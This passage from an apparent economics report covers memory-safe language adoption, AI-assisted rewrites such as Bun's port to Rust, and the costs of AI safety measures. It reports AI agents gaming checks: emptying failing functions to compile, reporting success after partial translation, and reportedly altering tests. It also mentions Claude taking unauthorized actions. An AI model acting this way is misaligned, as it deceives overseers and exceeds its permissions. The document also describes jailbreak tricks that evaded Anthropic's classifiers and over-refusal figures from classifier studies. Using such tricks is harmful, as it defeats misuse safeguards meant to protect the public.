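This limits how far the directive can raise s, the share of the damage that the maker bears. In the first section's example, a company bore 20% of a possible $50 million loss and would adopt a $3 million safety tool only if its share rose above 60%. Suppose individuals suffer 30% of the damage and business customers the other 50%. If every individual won full compensation, the company's share would rise to 50%, and the tool would save it an expected $2.5 million, less than the tool's $3 million cost. In practice, individuals would recover less because many victims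 never sue.

The United States has gone less far. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration called for software makers to bear more liability, but Congress did not pass a law. Dempsey (2025) conceded in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally assume the idea was dead under Trump, but argued that it would serve the new administration's aims.

### The reply from C++

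Soon after the NSA's guidance appeared, Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, complained that officials had lumped C and C++ together and ignored decades of improvements, such as arrays that know their own length and pointers that free memory automatically. As an alternative, he proposed safety profiles, which are named sets of rules that a programmer can switch on for a piece of code. With a profile for array bounds, for example, the compiler would reject risky pointer arithmetic and add a check wherever the program uses an index. A team would keep its language, libraries and staff, and could fix old files when it had time. Herb Sutter argued in 2024 that C++ should aim for a very large reduction in memory errors rather than a guarantee of none.

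For old code, the C++ leaders are clearly right that their approach costs less. Hardened libraries, which are already in use, add bounds checks to the standard C++ arrays and strings, and a company can often switch them on by recompiling its code. Google did this across hundreds of millions of lines with almost no slowdown. Rewriting 100 million lines at $1,000 a line would cost $100 billion.

A hardened library also provides less protection than Rust. It can check only the arrays and strings that come from the library, and it does little about use-after-free errors, which were half of the serious memory bugs in Chromium. Stroustrup wants profiles to deal with those errors too, but the C++ committee left profiles out of C++26, the latest version of the language, although it included a hardened library. Rust's ownership rules catch use-after-free errors, but nobody has yet shown on a large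 scale that a compiler can catch most of them in ordinary C++ without rejecting a lot of correct code or requiring programmers to rewrite their code.

The cost advantage is also much smaller for new code, because there is nothing to rewrite. Google's experience on Android suggests that a team that knows Rust can work at least as fast in it as in C++, so a company that switches mainly pays for training and for connecting the two languages.

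BSA, a trade group for large software companies, took a position between the two. *The Great Despiser* (2024), an analysis by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, reports that BSA wanted more tools and training, and incentives to write new code in safe languages rather than a focus on converting old code. BSA also reminded officials that security teams never have enough money or people. DFRLab finds this mostly reasonable, but notes that opponents can raise the same objection to any security proposal until policymakers have a way to compare costs and benefits.

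CISA and the FBI came close to adopting BSA's view. In their 2025 revision, which followed 78 public comments, they suggest that a company might write new components in a memory-safe language and protect old code with compiler or hardware features, then gradually rewrite the riskiest parts. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long C++ should remain an acceptable choice for new products.

### What the pressure changed

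The best-known adopters acted before the government called for memory-safe code. NVIDIA tried SPARK in 2018, Android began its shift around 2019, and Microsoft publicly argued for a safer language the same year. Linux merged its first Rust code in October 2022, a month before the NSA's guidance. To some extent the companies influenced the government, since officials could cite what Microsoft and Google had already found.

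In July 2024 Miller wrote that "little has changed" despite strong official guidance. Her evidence includes an index of language popularity, in which C++ gained about as much between 2020 and 2024 as C lost. The index is based on web searches, so it is a weak measure of what companies write. During the same years safe languages came to make up most of Android's new code, a change that would hardly show up in such an index. Miller was also writing less than two years after the NSA's guidance, which is very early to judge its effect on products that take years to design. Still, nobody has identified a major company that switched because of the advice.

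The effects of the government advice are hard to measure, but the clearest may be on C++ itself. Its leaders had worked on safety for years, but they cited the government documents when they urged the committee to hurry. The advice may also have helped engineers inside companies. People at the Consumer Reports meeting said that executives often did not treat memory safety as a top security problem, and a warning signed by the NSA and the FBI helps engineers argue for funding.

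Government advice alone leaves the adoption condition almost unchanged. It may persuade managers that failures are likelier or more damaging than they thought, but the company still pays for the tool and its customers still bear most of the losses. The Cyber Resilience Act does change that calculation, and it will matter most to companies unlike Google, such as makers of cheap routers and cameras that have never had to pay for years of repairs. Products that go on sale in 2028 will be the first real test, and many of their makers are choosing a programming language now.

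## How AI changes the cost of switching

Most companies have left their old C and C++ code alone because replacing it costs too much, about $1,000 a line by one industry estimate. In May 2026 one engineer, supervising AI agents, moved more than half a million lines of a widely used program to Rust in 11 days. At list prices the AI cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line.

### Why Bun left Zig

The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it in its coding product, Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the conversion. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an early version of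 its model Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic owned the code, supplied the AI, and had a commercial interest in the result.

JavaScript frees memory automatically and Zig does not, and Bun constantly passes data between the two. In one bug, Bun stored the address of the data for a network message, ran some of the user's JavaScript, and then sent the data, even though the JavaScript could have freed that memory. Sumner says the team ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock, yet such bugs kept appearing. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disputes the fuzzing claim in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), where he recalls Bun's team saying that it did no fuzzing.

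Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite them by hand, and would have to stop fixing bugs and adding features meanwhile. He thought that was out of the question, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. The delay seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the salaries.

### Eleven days

The conversion went through these stages:

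1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Claude turned both into written guides.
2. After a trial on three files, about 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448, keeping the old structure. At the peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
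3. Two more agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and repaired.
5. The agents kept repairing the code until it passed Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as well as the Zig one, and they make over a million separate checks.

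Sumner mostly watched for problems and changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. When he asked them to get everything to compile, for example, they emptied the functions that had errors, and he had to rule that out.

The reviewers caught mistakes that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code passed a block of memory to a C library, and Rust would have automatically freed the block while the library was still using it. The library would then have freed it a second time. Rust's ownership rules cannot prevent this because the compiler cannot check what the C library does with the memory.

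### What the new version was like

Sumner measured the Rust version as 2% to 5% faster on a range of tasks. Kelley objects that the gain came from an optimisation across files that Zig also supports. That may be right, but Rust not making Bun slower matters more for the decision to switch. The developer Willison (2026) reports that Bun's first stable Rust release followed in August 2026. The release notes list much larger savings in memory and processor time, but Bun's developers attribute those mainly to changes in how Bun allocates and collects memory.

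A fixed memory leak is better evidence that the language helped. The old Bun leaked about 3 MB each time a program used it to bundle a project. After 2,000 bundles, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but wasn't confident enough in the change to accept it, because Zig has no equivalent of Rust's automatic clean-up. Prisma, an outside company that hosts programs on Bun, also reports that a leak and a stuck pool of database connections disappeared in the Rust version.

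The conversion introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's "debug_assert!" drops the expression from the finished program. One such expression also added a file to a list, so the finished program never added the file.

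About 4% of Bun's Rust code, some 27,000 lines, was in unsafe blocks when Sumner wrote in July. Android has a similar share, but its engineers wrote their unsafe code for Rust, while much of Bun's is Zig code in Rust syntax. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a bug report, also describes a problem outside those blocks two days after the merge, in which a function labelled safe could leave a reference to memory the program had already freed.

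### Whether passing the tests was enough

Kelley asks how tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could verify a million lines that no person had fully reviewed. heise's *AI Porting* reports another complaint, that the conversion altered some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but tests could still have been changed.

Kelley's objection is partly right. The old tests missed memory bugs because those often depend on rare timing, but tests are much better at detecting that a function now returns the wrong answer. In safe Rust, the compiler catches most memory bugs, so the compiler and the tests complement each other fairly well, but neither covers the unsafe blocks. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that checking some 13,000 of these blocks is the hard part of the job, and that faster translation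 therefore helps little.

This also affects the price. A contributor to a forum thread, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says that an ordinary rewrite would have produced code in normal Rust style, whereas Bun still has that work to do. Kelley adds that Sumner left out compilation speed, which affects engineers every day.

The comparison with $1,000 a line is misleading. Sumner thinks three engineers could have done the work by hand in a year. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $900,000, or about $1.70 a line. Compared with that, using AI was about five times cheaper and 33 times faster. The industry estimate is probably for much harder cases, where the tests are poor and the code's author isn't available to explain it.

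### Who else can do it

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that repeating Bun's rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work. Some other teams apparently meet these conditions. GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents in 800,000 lines of Rust, and Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of that size was not affordable before AI agents. Google used AI to translate giflib, an old C library for reading images, to Rust without losing speed, though InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation still needed human oversight.

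Easier switching does not always lead to a safer language. Anthropic describes another employee moving a Python program to TypeScript over a weekend, but both languages were already memory-safe. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer whom Willison quotes, concluded from Bun that languages no longer lock their users in and that "Rust is expendable". A company that can switch to Rust in two weeks can also leave it that quickly if compiling is slow or hiring is hard.

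Easier switching would have helped Ada, which many firms rejected in the 1980s and never reconsidered after its tools improved. It also means that a safe language has to remain worth using. If companies stay with Rust when leaving is easy, their choice will be better evidence of its value than most of the histories so far provide.

### Old C code is harder

Many old C programs have few tests and no written specification. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called TRACTOR in June 2025 to translate them automatically. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of Rust written by a skilled developer. Six teams are competing, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their translators. Its *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) covers correctness, safety, style and speed.

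In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, the programme's manager, Wallach (2026), thinks it is too early to name a winner and that showing a translation is equivalent to the original is harder than producing it. One of Wallach's examples is a C program that copies a typed password into a space for eight characters. A longer password can overwrite the variable that records whether the password was correct, and so let an intruder in. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw. The new program is better but not equivalent to the old one, so it would fail a test that required identical behaviour for every input.

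Translators that follow fixed rules avoid this problem by copying nearly everything, including what made the original program unsafe. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared one such translator, C2Rust, with AI methods on 24 C programs, most of them over 1,000 lines long.

| Method | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed the tests | Share of lines that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
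| C2Rust, fixed rules | 62.5% | 20.8% | 69.6% |
| CRUST-Bench, an earlier AI method | 45.8% | 25.0% | Not reported |
| ORBIT, AI agents with separate checks | 100% | 91.7% | About 0.1% |

ORBIT translates one function at a time, starting with those that the others depend on, and ordinary software checks each step. The checks matter because a coding agent working alone reported success after translating only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the tests. Some agents replaced a function's contents with a note to write it later. ORBIT succeeded on 9 of the 13 hardest programs in one set of TRACTOR tests. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used, but the programs were also hundreds of times smaller than Bun.

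Microsoft has considered translation on a far larger scale. In late 2025 one of its job advertisements set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", as part of a plan to replace its C and C++ by 2030. The company then said this was a research project and that it was not rewriting Windows with AI. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls the idea dangerously naive. A few months later Sumner worked at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month, well above the target, but he was translating a program he had largely designed.

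*Compiling C to Safe Rust, Formalized* (2024), by Aymeric Fromherz of the French institute Inria and Jonathan Protzenko of Microsoft, describes a stricter method that does not use AI. It accepts only a limited subset of C and produces Rust with no unsafe code. Fromherz and Protzenko used it to translate a formally verified cryptographic library of 80,000 lines. Ordinary C programs break the method's restrictions much more often than this library does.

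### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

AI models have also become much better at writing proofs, which cover the inputs that tests miss.

A model's mistakes do little harm when it writes proofs, because a proof checker, which is a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If a model writes 99 wrong proofs and one right one, the checker rejects the 99, and the only loss is computer time. Nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. Bun's reviewers offered no such guarantee, since they were copies of the same model and could have missed the same mistakes.

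Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, forecast in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that AI would make proving code correct part of ordinary software development. His example of how much work this used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. Kleppmann also expects demand for proofs to grow, because people can't review all the code that AI writes and would rather have a proof that the code is correct than read the code.

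*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. Most of the tasks were small. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (the language Amazon used for Cedar), 44% in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solvers fill in many proof steps automatically, which probably explains much of the difference.

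AI has since been used to rewrite larger programs. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura described how a colleague had used Claude to rewrite zlib, a common compression library, in Lean. Claude, which had no special training in writing proofs, also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

### Saying what the program should do

The zlib result also shows that a checker can't determine whether a theorem covers every requirement that matters. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. To exclude it, somebody has to state that the output must follow the zlib format, and perhaps how small it should be. An AI model can suggest such requirements, but only people can decide whether the list matches what they want.

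Earlier projects suggest how much work AI would leave for people. If AI had done all of Tokeneer's coding and proof, the team would still have had 71% of the work left, including the requirements and the specification. For the SPARK library of search trees, AI could write the long statements that guided the solvers, because the checker would reject any that were wrong. People would still have to read the contracts, which were twice as long as the code.

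If the specification has gaps, an agent that works until the checker accepts its program may also produce one that passes but doesn't do what was intended. The agents in Farrukh and colleagues' tests similarly met the wording of their task without doing the task. A weak specification is therefore riskier when an AI writes the program than when the writer is an engineer who knows what the program is for.

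Proof will probably spread first where a specification already exists, as with encryption standards and file formats. A slow but simple program can also serve as the specification for a faster one.

### Keeping old code gets riskier

AI can also find flaws in code that stays in C. In a 2025 competition, AI systems searched open-source software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, at about $152 per successful task.

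In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Claude Fable 5, which converted Bun, belongs to the same class of models.

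Stronger attackers raise p, the term in the adoption condition for how much a safe language lowers the chance of a serious failure. The company in the first section's example refused a $3 million tool that would save it an expected $1 million. If attackers using AI double p to 20%, the expected saving rises to $2 million, which is still less than the tool's cost. If AI also cuts the cost of switching to $1.5 million, the company switches, though it would not have done so after either change alone.

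Defenders can use the same models to repair their C code, which lowers p again, and to repair Rust code. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes AI agents that found 269 defects in 19 widely used Rust libraries that connect to C or C++, and 15 more in Linux's Rust code. Of the 269, 213 were undefined behaviour, the kind of error that safe Rust is supposed to exclude. Many may be impossible to exploit, but Android's Rust code may have very few known flaws partly because people had searched so little for them.

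Google's argument for leaving old code alone was that people find few remaining flaws in it. If AI finds many that people missed, that argument weakens just as rewriting becomes cheaper. Repairing the old code instead works only where the repairs reach users. Many owners of cheap routers and cameras never install updates, so their devices can stay vulnerable for years after the maker fixes the code.

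## What safety costs AI developers

AI has made it much cheaper to move software to a safer language, but the companies that build AI models have their own safety costs. Some of these have fallen quickly. The first version of one misuse filter added almost 24% to the computing cost of running a model, and a later version added about 1%. Other costs, such as the sales a company loses by holding a model back, have no published figures.

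### Paying the tax or reducing it

The safety tax is what a developer loses by building an aligned system, meaning one that does what people intend, instead of the system it could have built without that effort. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI risk, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, the developer loses nothing by aligning the system and has no reason not to. If the tax is total, alignment destroys everything useful about the system, and the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none.

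The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In 2017 he argued that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that took every shortcut, or two years more if that was less. The 50% was a judgement rather than a measurement, based largely on other kinds of engineering, such as nearly bug-free NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line. Such multiples vary widely between projects. Tokeneer's proved code took about twice as much work per line as ordinary code.

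Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularized the term. His 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment* distinguished two responses. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them one at a time or by helping them all agree to accept it. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or by making the other kinds easier to align. The Pentagon tried the first response when it ordered contractors to use Ada. Microsoft's SLAM was an example of the second, since driver authors got the benefit of a proof without having to write one.

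### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release. The close equivalents for safe programming tools are slower programs, engineering effort and later delivery.

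Developers usually measure lost performance by the drop in a model's test scores, which is hard to convert into money. Leike proposed measuring how much more computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. Suppose an unaligned model solves 75% of a set of problems and the aligned version solves 50%. If the operator runs the aligned model twice on every problem, and the attempts are independent, both attempts fail 25% of the time, so at least one is right 75% of the time. This doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%.

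When only some tasks need extra attempts, the tax is

T = f × (n − 1)

where f is the share of tasks that need them and n is the number of attempts on each. Leike's example is four attempts on 10% of tasks, for which the post gives a tax of 40%. That is a slip, because the model would have made one attempt at those tasks anyway. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one run each and 10 need four, which makes 130 runs instead of 100. The tax is 30%.

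The measure leaves out the cost of picking the right answer from several attempts. Extra attempts also can't recover an answer that the model always refuses to give.

How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a product, because customers of AI services can switch easily. A company that uses AI for its own safety research might be able to bear a much larger tax. If the research would cost 1% of the next model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

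### InstructGPT's negative tax

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it often failed to do what users asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
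2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. OpenAI trained the first model further, rewarding it for answers that the second model rated highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion and needs roughly a hundred times as much computing to write each word. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of what to do. Alignment made the model better at what people wanted from it, so the performance tax was negative.

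The model got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI removed most of these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique that caused large losses in performance.

The other two taxes were moderate. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3. Leike roughly guessed that the whole effort, including staff and contractors, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time, but OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing much of the data and code. Leike warned that this saving might not last, because the method depends on people judging answers, and future models will do work that people struggle to judge.

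### Who the safety is for

InstructGPT was safer in ways that users could notice. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it also usually followed instructions that could harm other people. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI had allowed it to follow harmful instructions and left refusal training for later work.

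The negative tax therefore applies to safety that customers want. A company can charge for a model that follows instructions and invents fewer facts, so these gains count towards B in the adoption condition. Refusing to help make a biological weapon mainly protects people who aren't customers. Honest customers gain little from the refusal and lose something whenever the model wrongly refuses a harmless request.

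Many safety measures protect both the customer and other people. Monitoring an AI agent might stop it from deleting the customer's files or from breaking into a stranger's computer.

Leike gives DALL·E 2, OpenAI's tool for making pictures from descriptions, as an example of a product that may have lost customers because of its safety restrictions. OpenAI launched it with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

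### Reasoning lost to safety training

More recent research has measured the performance tax on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, two kinds of safety training. One used SafeChain, a dataset of long chains of reasoning about harmful requests. The other used DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. They measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave harmful answers.

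| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse on these tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

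Leike's measure gives a rough estimate of the tax if we assume that every question is equally hard and that something always picks out the right answer. The SafeChain model would then need a second attempt at about 29% of the questions to recover its old accuracy, and the DirectRefusal model would need about 2.6 attempts per question, a tax of 160%. The real figures would be higher, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions. The development tax was tiny by comparison, since the safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips.

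The method was crude, however. Huang and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 safety examples five times without mixing in ordinary problems, although OpenAI had limited InstructGPT's performance losses by mixing in ordinary text. One of the three tests has only 30 questions. The paper's example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word, which many people would want a model to answer.

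The loss of accuracy also varied between models. On the science test, SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by only one point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's model lost little accuracy because the SafeChain examples, written by a related model, resembled its own reasoning.

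Researchers have since proposed many ways to lower this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as using shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples, or freezing during safety training the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods helped but left a slight loss.

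*SAVeR²* (November 2026) tries to avoid the loss by selecting moderately difficult training examples and rewarding answers that a program can check. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training, or zero if there is no drop. A negative tax like InstructGPT's is impossible under that definition, which is one reason to be careful when comparing figures from different papers. Researchers were still publishing remedies in late 2026, which suggests the problem remained, at least for openly available models.

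### What misuse filters cost

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic has published the costs of several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it developed mainly to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

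The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) bases its estimate of the computing cost on the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the classifiers would have to process in 1,000 real exchanges with Claude. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the estimate depends heavily on how people were using Claude at the time.

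Attackers could still get past this version by splitting a request into pieces hidden in code, or by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". The first classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and an answer about food flavorings looks harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced these classifiers with one that checks both together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this more than halved successful jailbreaks but increased computing by 50%.

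The next step was to stop running the compute-heavy classifier on every exchange. When Claude processes a request, it produces internal signals that differ between harmful and harmless requests. A simple probe checks these signals with almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced them. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to the classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

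| Version | Added computing | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers | 23.7% | 0.38 points more than without them |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 50% | Not reported |
| Probe first, then a fuller check | About 1% | 0.05% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the final system, reports that it uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange in full. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that worked across all the test questions. The filter therefore became more effective while using less compute, much as bounds checks came to add almost no running time once compilers improved.

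The fall in refusals is less certain than the fall in computing. Anthropic had said that the first version's 0.38-point increase in refusals was not statistically significant, so part of it may have been chance. The 0.05% figure, or one harmless request refused in 2,000, comes from a month of real use with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is an average, and the rate could be much higher among the people most affected, such as biologists.

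### Six weeks or three days

A filter that is cheap to run can still delay a product. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed new laws and described delays the company had already accepted. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

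Anthropic separately postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. (Anthropic had paused some training earlier in the year after Claude took unauthorized actions, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.)

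Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

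The six-week delay has a smaller effect than the 14-day wait in the group's model because it holds up only the large training run. Research continues, and Anthropic can use what it learns in those six weeks to improve the run. The 14-day wait recurs with every new generation and limits how much each AI model can help build the next.

| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
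|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to stress how little six weeks achieves. Anthropic has a reason to stress how much it is giving up.

Neither figure measures the commercial cost. A model that goes on sale six weeks late may lose six weeks of revenue even if research has barely slowed. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed company and other rumours about Anthropic were circulating.

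Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, and pointed to the researchers Anthropic was moving to safety work. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to judge.

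### Costs without figures

There are few public figures on how much leading AI companies put into safety. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Without the total number of staff in safety and in model-building, outsiders can't work out what share of the company's effort goes to safety. Microsoft published an estimate of the labour in its security initiative, but no leading AI company seems to have published an equivalent.

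Even with full accounts, someone would have to decide which spending counts as safety. For example, OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT, which customers preferred to GPT-3, so an accountant could reasonably record that team's pay under either safety or product development.

How much performance the strongest models lose to safety training is also unknown. Huang and colleagues could compare a model before and after safety training because they did the training themselves. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT because their developers sell only the finished version. Even the developers may not have a clean comparison if they train for safety and usefulness together.

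Refusal rates leave out people who stop asking. A security researcher whose legitimate requests are refused a few times may move to another model, which lowers the refusal rate. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he gives no dollar figure.

The largest unknown is how much it would cost to make AI safe enough. All the measurements so far are of the cost of partial safety. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as neither fully aligned nor fully safe, and Anthropic's 1% figure covers protection against one kind of misuse, but not against a model pursuing aims of its own. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices and slowing down, without stopping. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

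## Whether the lessons apply to competing AI companies

If moving Android to Rust had delayed Google by a few weeks, Google might have lost some sales. An AI company delayed by a few weeks may fear falling behind a rival permanently, and a careless rival could cause a disaster that harms the careful company too. The factors that led companies to adopt safer programming tools may therefore have less effect in AI, or none.

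### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, a number between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
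4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. At a level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

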